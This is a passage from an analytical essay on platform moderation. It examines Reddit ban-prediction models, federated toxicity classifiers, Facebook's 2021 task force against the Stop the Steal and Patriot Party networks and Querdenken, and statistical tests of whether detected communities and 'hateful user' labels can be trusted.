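This evidence is observational, and only 43 of the 120 subreddits had received media attention beforehand. Journalists and users may notice harms that a toxicity score misses, such as threats in polite language, in which case Reddit was right to listen to them. Either way, a model trained on these bans will partly predict which forums attract complaints, and a group with many organised enemies may receive more complaints than its conduct warrants.

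Because the method learns from a platform's past bans, it is easy to redirect at other targets. Suppose a government pressed a platform to close ten opposition forums. The monthly procedure in the simulation would treat them as cases the model had missed and add them to the training data. The next month's model would be more likely to flag forums with similar vocabulary or with members from the closed ones, and an engineer maintaining the code might not notice anything unusual.

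Outsiders would also struggle to notice, because Reddit provides no official list of quarantined communities. Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) asked the company for one for their paper *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit*, but got no response.

### Do explanations and human reviewers solve the problem?

Habib and colleagues recommend using such tools only to help human moderators decide where to look. They point to reports of discrimination against LGBTQ creators by YouTube's automated moderation and of racial profiling by predictive policing systems. They also chose models that let an administrator inspect how a prediction was made and overrule it.

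This does address some errors. The model flagged r/KotakuInAction for its vocabulary, high toxicity and negative press, and an administrator can check the first two against what people write there. If a community were flagged mainly because many of its members came from a banned forum, the administrator could decide that this was not enough.

The random forest was more accurate than logistic regression but harder to interpret. The importance scores the researchers took from it rank the features but do not show how much each one matters. Logistic regression gives a weight for every feature, but its F1 on sanctioned subreddits never exceeded 70%.

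Habib and colleagues present the tool as giving administrators "a scientific rationale" for their decisions, but the model learned what counts as problematic from the same administrators' earlier decisions. A high score is therefore not fully independent support for a new ban. It can show that a forum resembles those banned before, but not that the earlier bans were fair.

Human review can catch a model's mistakes, but it offers little protection when the reviewer's employer wants to silence a group rather than apply the rules fairly. In that case, an explanation based on shared members helps the censor by showing which forums people from a closed one have moved to.

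### What quarantines and bans achieved

The usefulness of an early warning depends on how well the action that follows it works. Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied the quarantines of r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum, in 2018 and r/The_Donald in 2019. They compared activity in the six months before and after each quarantine and used 100 similar subreddits per forum to account for trends across Reddit. The number of new users fell by 79.5% in r/TheRedPill and 58% in r/The_Donald. Posting fell by about half in r/TheRedPill but hardly changed in r/The_Donald. The level of misogynistic language in r/TheRedPill and of racist language in r/The_Donald stayed the same.

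Quarantine therefore limited recruitment without changing how members talked. This is a reason to act early, while a forum is still growing, but it also makes false alarms more harmful. Hiding a forum from search results could be just as effective at keeping newcomers from a harmless support group or a political opposition group.

The evidence on whether bans change users' behaviour is mixed. Research on the first large bans, in 2015, found that people who stayed on Reddit used much less hate speech afterwards, according to the review in Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021), *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* The 2019 version of Habib and colleagues' study, which covered more subreddits, found no significant change in how often members made offensive comments after a ban or quarantine. Many of these members remained active in other hateful forums.

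*Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024) examines Reddit's mass ban of June 2020. The study followed 16,828 regular commenters from 15 of the most popular banned subreddits and a comparison group from large forums that stayed open. After the ban, 15.6% of the commenters from banned subreddits stopped commenting on Reddit, compared with about 2% of the comparison group. Those who stayed became 4.1% less toxic on average, but about 5% of users became over 70% more toxic. These users had a limited effect on the platform, since most did not become more active or attract more attention.

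Because people respond so differently to moderation, some researchers now try to predict a user's response before a platform acts. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) looks for the features that best predict how a user's activity and toxicity will change after an intervention. This could spare people a sanction that would only make them angrier, though it requires another profile of each user.

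Banning a Reddit community can have harmful effects outside Reddit. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed r/The_Donald and r/Incels to the websites their members set up. Daily posts dropped by 55% and 73% relative to earlier averages, and both communities attracted fewer newcomers. But among posts that mentioned r/The_Donald's favourite targets, such as Democrats, the share that was toxic rose by about 42%. The incel community showed no significant change in toxicity. The researchers urge platforms to act before a toxic community is large enough to support its own site, which is a reason to try to predict which communities will be banned.

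Bans may also affect people who had nothing to do with the banned forums. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) examined Voat, a rival site that took in users after several waves of Reddit bans. In Voat's general humour forum, average toxicity rose from about 0.10 in early 2015 to over 0.25 by 2018, while toxicity in Reddit's equivalent forum stayed flat. The rise followed the bans, but other changes at Voat could also explain it.

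### Keeping the labels on each server

One response to the concentration of power over labels is to let many separate moderators assign them. Moderation already works this way in the Fediverse, a collection of social networks such as Mastodon and Pleroma that run on independent servers, each with its own rules. *DeTox-Fed* (Leonidou, Salamanos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets these servers train a toxicity classifier together without pooling their data.

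Each server builds a graph in which the nodes are conversations and an edge joins two conversations that share participants. It discards edges that could easily be due to chance. Its moderators label some conversations as toxic or non-toxic, and the server trains a graph neural network on these labels. The servers combine their training through federated learning. Each sends its network's updated parameters, but not the conversations or labels, to a coordinator, which averages the updates from many servers and sends the result back for another round.

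The system's scores were moderate, with a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for toxic and non-toxic conversations) of about 70% on Pleroma using 200 labelled conversations per server, and about 75% on Mastodon using 500. The researchers estimated that training and testing it on the Mastodon data would cost about 32 cents on rented computers, so even the operator of a small server could afford it.

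However, the labels in the test came from software rather than from moderators' decisions. Leonidou and colleagues generated them with Detoxify, a program that scores the toxicity of text, and in a second test with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Under their default rule for the Detoxify labels, a conversation of up to 100 replies counted as toxic if it contained at least one toxic reply. The results show that servers can learn such labels together, but they do not show how well the system would handle communities that disagree about what is toxic.

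Federated learning offers some protection against central control. No company or agency receives a single archive of conversations and moderation decisions, and no central administrator can relabel every server's data. A server pressed to treat criticism of the government as toxic would contribute only one set of updates among many.

Leonidou and colleagues acknowledge that sharing updates carries no formal guarantee of privacy, so the system sets no mathematical limit on what a coordinator could learn about the underlying data from those updates. Averaging also means that each server receives a model influenced by how other servers label toxicity, even if it never receives the labels themselves.

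The design does not protect members from the people who run their server. Those people hold the raw conversations, choose the labels and can train a model without the coordinator. Since the edges come from shared participation, the system can also classify a conversation partly by where else its participants have talked.

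## Facebook's programme against harmful networks

The Reddit model was trained on forums that administrators had already banned. Facebook's staff went further in early 2021, when they mapped the people spreading a political slogan and used what they learned to hold back a proposed new party, although founding a party did not break the company's rules.

Outsiders know about the programme mainly through leaks. In April 2021, BuzzFeed News published an internal report by members of the Disaggregating Harmful Networks Taskforce, a group of Facebook employees who studied how harmful movements grow and how to break them up. Frances Haugen, a former employee and whistleblower, later included the report in her disclosures to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to NPR (2021). In October 2021, the Wall Street Journal used further internal documents for an article that Fox Business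 also published, as *Facebook increasingly suppresses political movements it deems dangerous*. Facebook replied, in BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20*, that the task force's work was "not a definitive report" but the product of one of many teams.

### From Stop the Steal to the Patriot Party

Stop the Steal was a campaign based on the false claim that Donald Trump had won the 2020 presidential election. Kylie Jane Kremer, a pro-Trump activist, started a Facebook group with that name on election night. It gained 361,000 members in less than 24 hours without any promotion from Facebook's algorithms, according to another Journal article, which Fox Business republished as *Facebook knew calls for violence plagued 'Groups,' now plans overhaul*. Facebook closed the group on 5 November, citing calls for violence, and copycat groups appeared. On 8 January 2021, two days after Trump supporters stormed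 the US Capitol, BuzzFeed News still found 66 active Stop the Steal groups.

The task force blamed "piecemeal" enforcement. Staff had judged each group and page separately and could remove one only when it had enough violations of its own.

The Patriot Party was a loose collection of Trump supporters who wanted an alternative to the Republican Party, and it grew quickly after the riot. Some of its supporters were openly violent. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* describes members of the party's Facebook groups recruiting for local militias and exchanging military tactics.

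### Who did the inviting

About 67% of Stop the Steal group members joined through an invitation, and 0.3% of inviters sent 30% of the invitations. If people accepted these invitations as often as any others, the most active inviters brought in about a fifth of all members (30% of 67%). The 67% covers invitations from everybody, although BuzzFeed News attributed all of it to 137 "super-inviters", who had each invited at least 500 people to the largest group. Of the super-inviters, 88 ran other Stop the Steal groups, and 125 had probably disguised where they lived.

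This points to organised recruitment, but there was also plenty of ordinary enthusiasm. A third of members joined without an invitation, and 82% of inviters had invited fewer than ten people. The task force conceded that a democratic or human rights movement might legitimately recruit in the same way. It treated rapid recruitment as a sign of harm only when it came with hateful or violent content.

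### Building an information corridor

The task force also wanted to know who was spreading the message outside the groups. To find out, it built what it called an information corridor, the part of the social network where a particular message circulates. Community detection starts from links alone, whereas this method starts from people's words:

1. Investigators found the users who posted the most language attacking the legitimacy of the election and who used a wide variety of such terms. They called these 6,450 people "high engagers".
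2. They fanned out to everyone the high engagers had interacted with.
3. Among these contacts, they kept the people who also used a lot of the language, or whom a classifier rated as likely to use it.
4. Within the resulting corridor, they looked for a tightly linked core by k-core decomposition.

A k-core is the largest subgraph in which every node has at least k edges to other nodes in that subgraph. An analyst can find it by repeatedly removing every node with fewer than k edges until no such node remains. *k-core decomposition*, a paper on visualising large networks, sets out this procedure.

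Suppose Dana, Eli, Fay and Gus have all interacted with one another. Hugo has interacted with Dana, Eli and Iris, and Iris only with Hugo. To find the 3-core, the analyst first removes Iris, who has only one edge. That leaves Hugo with two edges, so the analyst removes him too. The other four each have three edges left, so they form the 3-core.

The method detects mutual contact rather than popularity. A celebrity with a thousand followers who never interact with each other is not in the 2-core, because removing the followers leaves the celebrity with no edges. But a k-core could as easily be a circle of friends as a group of conspirators.

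### What the numbers can show

The task force found that 4,025 of the 6,450 high engagers (which it gave as 63%) were directly connected to one another, meaning they had exchanged messages or interacted with each other's content. It concluded that most of the amplification came from "a cohesive movement". Presumably each of the 4,025 was linked to at least one other high engager, since linking every pair would have required about eight million connections.

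Whether 63% is high depends on what the figure would be by chance. If each high engager had 150 contacts chosen at random from 200 million users, about 0.5% of high engagers would have another high engager among their contacts. If the contacts were instead chosen at random from one million people who post heavily about politics, the figure would be about 62%. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show that political enthusiasts could reach the observed figure just by talking to each other. The task force did not report how connected the heaviest posters on another political topic were.

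The share of connected users rose to 77% when the task force used the full corridor. The increase adds little evidence of cohesion, because the investigators had selected the additional people for their contact with high engagers.

The task force also measured how much harmful content different parts of the network produced.

| Users | Additional hate speech | Additional violence and incitement |
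|---|---|---|
| All corridor members | 33% | 31% |
| Amplifiers, who had links to many corridor members | 40% | 98% |
| The core | 45% | 85% |
| People who interacted most with heavy inviters | 49% | 92% |

The first row compares corridor members with the broader community around the high engagers. The published text does not specify the comparison group for the other rows.

These differences could help moderators decide where to look. They are weaker evidence that the network made anyone more hateful, because the investigators selected the corridor's members by their language. People who constantly post that an election was stolen will probably post more angry messages than their contacts who don't, whether or not they belong to a network. They may also post more overall. If corridor members posted a third more than the people around them, and the same share of their posts was hateful, they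 would produce 33% more hate speech. The task force did not report adjusting for this.

The comparison based on heavy inviters avoids part of the problem because it selects people by their contacts rather than their words. However, the people who interact most with inviters are likely to be unusually active in general. To isolate the effect of the network, the task force could have compared equally active users of the slogan inside and outside the corridor, or the same people before and after they made contact with it.

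Even if the 33% figure is accurate, it is a poor basis for judging an individual. If 3% of the people around the corridor had posted hate speech and the share inside it was a third higher, or 4%, then 96% of corridor members would have posted none.

### Was the harm visible only in the network?

Facebook's main argument for acting on networks was that nobody could see the harm by examining people one at a time. The task force wrote that an individual's speech was protected, but that the movement as a whole made hate and the rejection of a fair election seem normal. Facebook's head of security policy made the argument publicly in September 2021, writing in *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks* that the potential harm from a tightly organised group "far exceeds the impact of each individual post or account" (Gleicher, 2021). The argument has some merit, because one person's doubts about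 a vote count are an ordinary part of politics, while thousands of people repeating a false claim and organising around it can put pressure on election officials.

But much of the harm was visible in individual groups, so moderators did not need to map the network to find them. Nearly 43% of Stop the Steal groups contained at least five items that Facebook classed as violence and incitement, compared with 0.89% of all civic groups (those about politics and social issues). This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because busy groups reach five items more easily.

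Facebook had also made it harder for itself to see what was happening. In *Broken Code*, Journal reporter Jeff Horwitz told Hendrix (2023) that Mark Zuckerberg ordered staff to stop monitoring attacks on the election's legitimacy as soon as the result was called. Hendrix said in the same interview that a technical error had for months prevented groups from receiving strikes for violence and incitement. When Facebook fixed it in October 2020, 10,000 groups received a strike and at least 500 of them soon disappeared from the platform. Better enforcement of existing rules could have achieved some of what the task force wanted from network analysis.

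The overlap between the two movements was also small. Among the groups that Facebook acted against, only 1.1% of Stop the Steal members joined a Patriot Party group, and the two movements' groups shared just 3 of about 1,000 administrators.

The 1.1% is low partly because the Stop the Steal groups were larger. Of the members of the Patriot Party groups, 6.5% had belonged to one of the Stop the Steal groups. If both percentages count the same people, the Stop the Steal groups had about six times as many members, and at most 17% of them could have joined the Patriot Party groups. Even so, more than nine in ten members of the Patriot Party groups had not belonged to any of the Stop the Steal groups.

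The task force also reported that, of the groups that members of disabled Stop the Steal groups went on to join, 20% were Patriot Party groups, which suggests a closer connection. The 20% is compatible with the 1.1% because it is a share of the groups joined, not of the people who joined them.

According to the task force, the Patriot Party did not spread widely because Facebook had learned from Stop the Steal and intervened in time. The low overlap is consistent with this explanation, but it would also be low if the two movements were largely separate. The task force itself described them as competitors and suspected that closing Stop the Steal groups might have helped the Patriot Party grow.

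### Holding back a party

Facebook removed some Patriot Party groups and made others less visible, especially those that users joined in large numbers after it closed another group. It temporarily restricted the people who posted and invited the most, and made it harder for organisers to share the party's content. In an internal memo quoted by the Journal, employees wrote that they had managed to "nip terms like Patriot Party in the bud".

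Larry Glenn, the treasurer of the American Patriot Party of the U.S., told the Journal that Facebook had been the party's main source of growth. He said his colleagues tried to take down posts that broke the rules after Facebook warned them, but it removed their group anyway. By October 2021 the party was dormant. Facebook's measures probably contributed, but the documents do not show how much. Interest might have faded after Joe Biden's inauguration in any case, and Facebook did not leave a similar movement alone for comparison.

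The task force was interested in potential recruits as well as organisers. Facebook studied data on more than 700,000 Stop the Steal supporters and used AI to predict which people were "most at risk" of being drawn into a movement it considered harmful. It hoped to redirect these "susceptible users" towards innocuous content.

Labelling people "at risk" is a particularly intrusive form of user profiling because it predicts what they may come to believe. Organisers had at least recruited others or published something. Facebook might have changed what an "at risk" person saw because of a guess, even if that person had done neither. The change might be harmless, or even protect someone from a violent group, but a recruiter for the same group could use the list of "at risk" people to find receptive ones.

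### Querdenken

In April 2021, some of the same employees turned their attention to Querdenken, a German movement against Covid-19 restrictions. They wanted to keep it from gaining recruits and to reduce contact between its existing members. Facebook ranked the movement's content lower in news feeds and stopped many users from receiving notifications about its posts.

Querdenken officially advocated nonviolence, and Facebook said it did not chronically violate the company's policies. However, German intelligence had placed Querdenken under surveillance, and participants had attacked police officers and journalists at several protests, as DW reported.

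On 16 September, days before Germany's federal election, Facebook openly removed about 150 accounts, pages and groups, including accounts of Querdenken's founder, Michael Ballweg. This was the first use of a new policy against "coordinated social harm", according to Dawn's *‘The big delete’* (2021). Gleicher defined this as mostly real users organising to break Facebook's rules systematically and cause harm on or off the platform. He wrote that this network had repeatedly posted health misinformation, hate speech and incitement to violence.

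That may be consistent with the company's milder view of the movement. Gleicher was describing a core network, and Facebook left other Querdenken content up. The hidden restrictions in April, however, seem to have affected the wider movement.

Facebook also shared its findings with law enforcement, policymakers, researchers and other companies. Gleicher did not say whether the findings included people's names. Either way, information that a platform gathers for moderation can reach a government that is already watching the movement.

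The Verfassungsblog commentary *Facebook suspends accounts of German Covid-19-deniers* (2021) objected that the removal had no legal basis other than Facebook's own standards. The EU's Digital Services Act, which now requires platforms to give users reasons for many such restrictions, did not yet exist.

### The case for and against acting on movements

Critics of the programme were especially concerned about its secrecy. People whose reach Facebook had limited could not find out unless it removed them or chose to disclose its actions, and they had no right of appeal. An organiser whose posts suddenly reached fewer people could easily conclude that supporters had lost interest. Matt Perault, a former director of public policy at Facebook, called the approach "predictive, behavioral censorship" and doubted that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

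Evelyn Douek, who taught law at Harvard, pointed out in Reuters' *FB cracks down on harmful real networks, using playbook against fakes* (2021) that harmful coordination often resembles a social movement. The policy would therefore depend on the definition of harm, which people understand very differently. As with Reddit's bans, whoever defines "harmful" determines which networks the method identifies.

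Others thought Facebook should have acted on networks sooner. In an interview described in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Lampe lauds Facebook’s removal of misinformation account network* (2021), Cliff Lampe, a professor of information, compared the old approach to stamping on cockroaches, since there are always more. The copies that replaced the first Stop the Steal group support his argument.

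Facebook's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had to make difficult trade-offs without the guidance it needed from lawmakers. A senior security official told the Journal that Facebook would disrupt a movement only if it had compelling evidence that tightly knit circles of users had produced the movement, and that those users were both connected to real-world violence or other harm and committed to breaking Facebook's rules. The official acknowledged that it was "very easy" to end up "picking and choosing".

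It is doubtful that the Patriot Party met this threshold. The task force found administrator-only groups where organisers coordinated, and other employees had noticed links between the party's promoters and armed movements. But the task force wrote that neither the Patriot Party nor Stop the Steal was directly mobilising offline harm. It had struggled to show that the movements were coordinated, because ordinary users had adopted and promoted them on their own. Facebook may have had stronger evidence than the leaked documents contain, but its official described the threshold only after the company had suppressed the party.

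Facebook was slower to act in Ethiopia, where the evidence of violence was stronger. In March 2021, a team distributed an internal report, "Coordinated Social Harm", which warned that armed groups there were using the platform to incite violence against ethnic minorities, according to CNN. That month, a Facebook team recommended removing a network aligned with the Fano militia. The network was recruiting, raising money and coordinating calls for violence. Despite the recommendation, two of its key accounts were still posting months later, Mail & Guardian reported. The newspaper found no evidence that their posts directly caused a massacre in the town of Aykel.

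### Slowing everyone down instead

Some employees wanted to slow the spread of all content so that Facebook would not have to choose between movements. Kang-Xing Jin, a senior manager and a friend of Zuckerberg's from Harvard, warned in late 2019 that automated recommendations and other design features helped false and inflammatory posts spread. Colleagues suggested removing the reshare button, slowing the fastest-spreading posts, or lowering the limit on group invitations, which was 2,250 a day.

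A lower limit on invitations can make a large difference without anyone having to know what a group is about or who its members are. Hendrix quotes a passage from Horwitz's book about one user who, in six months, sent 400,000 invitations to groups promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory. That is about 2,200 a day, just under the limit at the time. Under the limit of 100 a day that Facebook later introduced, the same user could have sent about 18,000.

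But such limits did not halt Stop the Steal. The task force found them effective "only to a certain extent", and a persistent inviter could still reach 500 people in five days. Ending algorithmic recommendations would not have prevented the first group's growth either, since the group reached 361,000 members without them.

Uniform limits also slow campaigns that most people would welcome. John Hegeman, who oversaw recommendations in the News Feed, argued that most viral content was acceptable and questioned whether cutting it back would be fair. He also objected on commercial grounds, saying that users who saw fewer reshared posts would "come back to Facebook less".

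Content-neutral rules can affect one political side more than the other. When Facebook's researchers examined the largest American civic groups in August 2020, most were on the right, so a limit on rapid growth would have affected the right more. But the group "Suburban Housewives Against Trump" was also near the top and would have faced the same limit. To apply the limit, Facebook would not have had to decide which side was more dangerous or keep a list of people susceptible to that side's message.

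Facebook adopted some of these ideas. It permanently stopped recommending civic and health groups and decided not to promote any group during its first 21 days. It also kept temporary limits on invitations and froze comment threads that its software classed as abusive. Only the 21-day delay and the invitation limits are content-neutral, since the other measures require Facebook to judge what people are discussing or how.

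The evidence does not show whether targeted or neutral measures work better. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) examines the 2020 election, when Facebook used both kinds. According to a summary by the Annenberg School for Communication, the study found that periods of intense emergency moderation generally coincided with drops in exposure to misinformation. But Facebook had changed many things at once, and Lazer told Northeastern Global News that "we can't really say which one of them mattered".

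Research on removing networks mostly concerns more extreme cases. *Disrupting hate*, a 2023 study of hate organisations on Facebook, found that disrupting these organisations reduced how much hateful content their audiences consumed and produced. The most closely connected users reacted badly at first, but this effect faded. The researchers could not observe what people did on other platforms.

Another study from 2023, *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*, examined users of Parler, a social network that went offline after the Capitol riot. These users became more active on other fringe platforms, and their total activity on fringe platforms did not fall significantly. This suggests that even if Facebook's measures caused the Patriot Party's decline on Facebook, the decline would be weak evidence that its supporters had lost interest in politics or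 violence.

### What became of the policy

Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, does not appear to have announced what became of the task force. The company renamed the policy. *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Agranovich et al., 2022) describes measures against "coordinated violating networks", groups of people who work together, using real or fake accounts, to break or evade the platform's rules. The report dates this work to the period after the 2020 election and attributes it to a multidisciplinary team.

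The examples involve clearer rule-breaking than the Patriot Party did. In India, Meta removed about 2,000 accounts, pages and groups that targeted women with sexual content and harassment. In South Africa, it removed about 200 that coordinated harassment of migrants. Investigators decided by hand how far each network extended, to avoid silencing innocent users. Nimmo and colleagues wrote, however, that Meta intended to add automated detection as it learned more. The following year, Horwitz told Hendrix that the company had laid off many of the experts it had trained to study such problems.

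In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would rely less on proactive moderation and more on users' reports. According to *The data makes it undeniable*, an opinion article in JNS, he described this as a trade-off between catching harmful content and wrongly removing innocent people's posts. By 2026, Meta was also deploying more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*.

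Meta kept its power to act on networks after these changes. As of August 2026, its *Account Integrity* rules allow it to restrict or disable an account for "close linkage" with a network that violates or evades its policies. Coordination within such a network is a separate ground, so an account may not need to have coordinated with anyone. The rules do not define how close a link must be. Meta promises to notify users whenever it removes content and, in most cases, to explain any restrictions, but these promises do not rule out undisclosed demotion of the kind it used against Querdenken.

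Governments may also want to use a platform's power to close groups. In October 2025, Facebook removed "ICE Sighting-Chicagoland", a group where residents shared information about immigration agents. Two days earlier, the activist Laura Loomer had posted a link to the group and tagged two members of Trump's cabinet. One of them, Attorney General Pam Bondi, then announced that Facebook had acted after "outreach" from the Justice Department. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta said the group had violated its policies against "coordinated harm". According to Common Dreams, Meta cited its rule on "Coordinating Harm and Promoting Crime", which forbids revealing the identities of undercover officers. This rule is separate from the 2021 policy, despite the similar name.

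The group's creator sued the government. In April 2026, federal judge Jorge Alonso found that the removal was probably the result of government coercion, according to Law & Crime's *'Government-coerced enforcement'*. Facebook had previously removed only five of the group's thousands of posts and tens of thousands of comments for breaking its rules. Facebook's policies did not call for closing a group because of a few members' violations.

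In May, Alonso ordered the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security to stop pressuring Facebook and Apple over such groups and apps, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *Justice Department can no longer pressure Facebook, Apple to remove ICE-sighting apps* (2026). The order applies to the government, so Facebook can still decide whether to restore the group.

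## Testing whether a community or a user label can be trusted

Facebook's task force described the users who posted most about a stolen election as a cohesive movement, without checking how closely other frequent posters were connected. Such checks matter because a community detection algorithm nearly always finds some communities, and a classifier gives every account a score, even when the evidence is weak. Researchers have proposed many tests, but Fortunato and Hric note that the field has no agreed protocol for validating its algorithms.

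### Communities produced by chance

*Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, by Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, examines networks whose links form by chance. In one example, each pair among 200 people has a 2% chance of being linked, which produces about 400 links. If an analyst divides these people at random into seven equal groups, each group will have about 8 internal links. But another possible division has about 36 internal links per group. It places 252 of the 400 links inside groups and has a modularity of about 0.49, which is higher than the 0.357 for two triangles of friends joined by a single friendship.

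Modularity corrects for chance as if the division had been chosen before the links were known, but the algorithm uses the links to find the division. There are so many ways to divide 200 people into groups that some will match chance patterns in the links of any network.

The usual remedy is to compare the result with a null model, a random network that shares some basic features with the real one. An analyst shuffles the links many times while keeping each account's number of links the same, runs the same algorithm on every shuffled network, and checks whether the real network scores higher. This is especially important for large networks because, as *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) shows, the highest possible score approaches 1 as a network gains more groups. The graph of 118 million web pages that Blondel and colleagues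 divided scored at least 0.984, which may partly reflect its size.

A network can pass this test even when most of the communities found in it are meaningless. Peixoto (2021), in *Descriptive vs. inferential community detection*, added a few links to a random network so that a handful of nodes were all connected to one another. Random networks of the same size had only a 0.2% chance of scoring as high, so the test correctly ruled out pure chance. The algorithm found the tight group more or less correctly, but it also reported seven meaningless communities. An investigator who relied on the test would have treated the members of each of the eight communities as associates.

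### Many good answers for one network

Good and colleagues also examined a ring of 24 groups, each with five people who all know one another and a single link to the next group. Most people would say that this network has 24 communities, which gives a modularity of 0.8674. Merging neighbouring groups in pairs raises the modularity to 0.8712, so an algorithm that maximises modularity returns 12 communities. Fortunato and Barthélemy had earlier described this problem as the resolution limit. In a large network, maximising modularity can fail to separate small groups.

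Even when the intuitive division scores highest, many others score almost as high. In a network of 20 sparsely connected groups of similar size, merging two of them lowers the score by at most 0.005, and there are at least 524,288 ways to combine the groups. Good and colleagues sampled high-scoring divisions of a bacterium's metabolic network and found that the largest groups differed substantially from one division to another. They expect social networks to behave similarly. Whether an account belongs to the "extremist" community may therefore depend on the random order in which the algorithm visited the nodes.

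To check whether a grouping is stable, an analyst can run the algorithm many times and count how often each pair of accounts ends up in the same group. If two accounts are rarely grouped together, the analyst should not treat them as associates because of a single run. But frequent agreement does not prove that a group is real. When Peixoto combined 100,000 high-scoring divisions of a small random network, they agreed substantially because every run found the same chance pattern.

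### Asking whether groups explain the links

Peixoto recommends replacing modularity with statistical inference. A stochastic block model is a recipe for generating networks. It assigns people to groups, then links each pair with a probability that depends on their groups. The degree-corrected version also allows some people to have far more links than others. An analyst runs the recipe backwards to find the groups most likely to have produced the observed network:

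P(b | A) = P(A | b) × P(b) / P(A)

Here A is the network and b is a division into groups. P(A | b) is the probability of the network given those groups, and P(b) is how plausible the division was before anyone looked at the links. P(A) is the same for every division, so it does not affect which division is most probable.

The method can also be understood as compression. P(A | b) × P(b) equals 2 to the power −Σ, where Σ is the number of bits needed to describe both the groups and the links. Assigning 100 people to two groups takes roughly 100 bits, one per person, so the method divides them only if that shortens the description of the links by more than 100 bits. In a random network, the division doesn't save enough bits, so the method returns a single group. In an artificial network with 30 built-in communities, inference found all 30, while modularity found 18.

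Newman, who helped invent modularity, has shown that maximising a generalised version of it can be equivalent to fitting a block model. Peixoto replies that this holds only when the analyst already knows the number of groups and the model's parameters, and every group has the same total number of links. Inference can also mislead if the model describes the network badly, and no known algorithm is guaranteed to find the best division of a large network in a reasonable time.

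Peixoto also suggests deciding whether inference is necessary by asking whether the conclusions would be less useful if the network turned out to be random. Someone who accuses a group of coordination would have to answer yes, but a censor who wants to disrupt communication might not. In one of Peixoto's random networks, the 13 apparent communities had no explanatory value, yet cutting 13 links would have split the network along their boundaries. Validity tests can prevent false conclusions about people, but they don't stop a censor from using invalid communities to separate them.

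### A real community may share nothing but introductions

People can form genuine clusters without having anything else in common. In *Emergence of network communities driven by local rules*, Vazquez (2025) simulated networks whose members were all of one type, with each newcomer linking to a random member and to one of that member's contacts. Once a network had more than 100 members, a degree-corrected block model almost always found at least two communities, and it found about 197 on average in networks of 100,000 members. When Vazquez shuffled the links, the block model no longer found communities, but modularity still did.

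Communities like these would pass a null-model test because introductions through friends created them. But a label such as "opposition supporters" needs separate evidence about what the members think.

Analysts often compare detected communities with known attributes, such as party or employer, and treat a match as proof that the algorithm works. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, argue that such attributes are not the correct answer. They prove that processes with different true groups can produce the same network, so analysts cannot identify the true groups from the links alone.

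The best-known example is a karate club whose 34 members split into two factions after a feud. Researchers usually check whether an algorithm recovers these factions. A standard block model tends to divide the club into leaders and followers instead, which is also a sensible description. One member had more social ties to the president's side and supported the president in the dispute, but joined the instructor's faction. He was two weeks from his black belt exam and would have had to start again as a novice under the president. Most algorithms put him in the wrong faction, and the links contain no information about his reason.

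When communities don't match an attribute, the attribute may be irrelevant or describe another aspect of the network, the network may have no communities, or the algorithm may have failed. In earlier work, Fortunato, Hric and Richard Darst compared detected communities with known groups in a collection of networks and found a poor match for every method they tried.

Peel and colleagues propose a test for the first possibility. It measures how well an attribute describes the network, then shuffles the attribute among the members many times to see how often a random assignment does as well. They applied it to friendship, advice and working relationships in a law firm. Two of five attributes described all three networks significantly better than chance, with p-values below 0.001. The lawyers' law school did not do so for any of them (p = 0.134 for friendship, 0.205 for advice and 0.922 for work).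 A low p-value means that an attribute has some connection with the links, but that connection can still be too weak to support a guess about any individual.

### How 544 Twitter accounts came to be labelled hateful

A label on a person needs different tests, starting with where the label came from. Ribeiro, Calais and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter*, collected 100,386 accounts in October 2017, with up to 200 tweets from each and about 2.3 million retweet links. They could not read every account, and a random sample would have contained few hateful ones. They selected accounts to read in three steps:

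1. They listed 23 terms used mostly in hate speech, such as "white genocide". Accounts that had used one started with a score of 1 and the rest with 0.
2. They replaced each account's score with the average of its own score and those of the accounts it had retweeted. They did this twice.
3. They sorted the accounts into four bands by score and sampled up to 1,500 from each.

Crowdworkers then read whole profiles and judged whether each account endorsed content that insulted or humiliated a group, or supported the narratives of hate groups. Three people judged each account, or up to five if they disagreed. They labelled 544 accounts hateful and 4,427 normal.

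The second step can raise a user's score because of the accounts she retweets, even if she has written nothing offensive. Suppose Nadia has used none of the 23 terms but has retweeted three accounts, two of which have used them. Her score becomes (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4, or 0.5. If those three accounts have retweeted nobody, their scores stay the same, and hers rises to 0.625 in the second round. In this study, the score only determined whether crowdworkers might read Nadia's tweets, and they could find her harmless, but a platform that acted on the score would be punishing her for what other people wrote.

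The sampling also affects how well the models appear to work. Hateful accounts made up 11% of those labelled, probably a far higher share than on Twitter as a whole. Hateful users who avoided the 23 terms and retweeted nobody like themselves would have landed in the lowest band with a great many ordinary users, so the sample probably contains too few of them. This makes detecting hateful users through their links look easier than it is.

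Twitter's suspensions provide a second label. By mid-January 2018, Twitter had suspended 96 of the 544 hateful accounts and 40 of the normal ones. Hateful accounts were about 20 times as likely as normal ones to be suspended, but more than four in five were still active.

### What the retweet graph added

Ribeiro and colleagues' best conventional model, which used an account's words, activity and position in the network, reached an F1 of 52% in detecting hateful accounts. GraphSAGE, a graph neural network, reached 67%, and AUC rose from 88% to 95%. F1 rose less for predicting suspensions, from 48% to 56%.

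The conventional model classified 84.6% of the labelled accounts correctly and GraphSAGE 90.9%, but a program that labelled every account normal would have classified 89% correctly.

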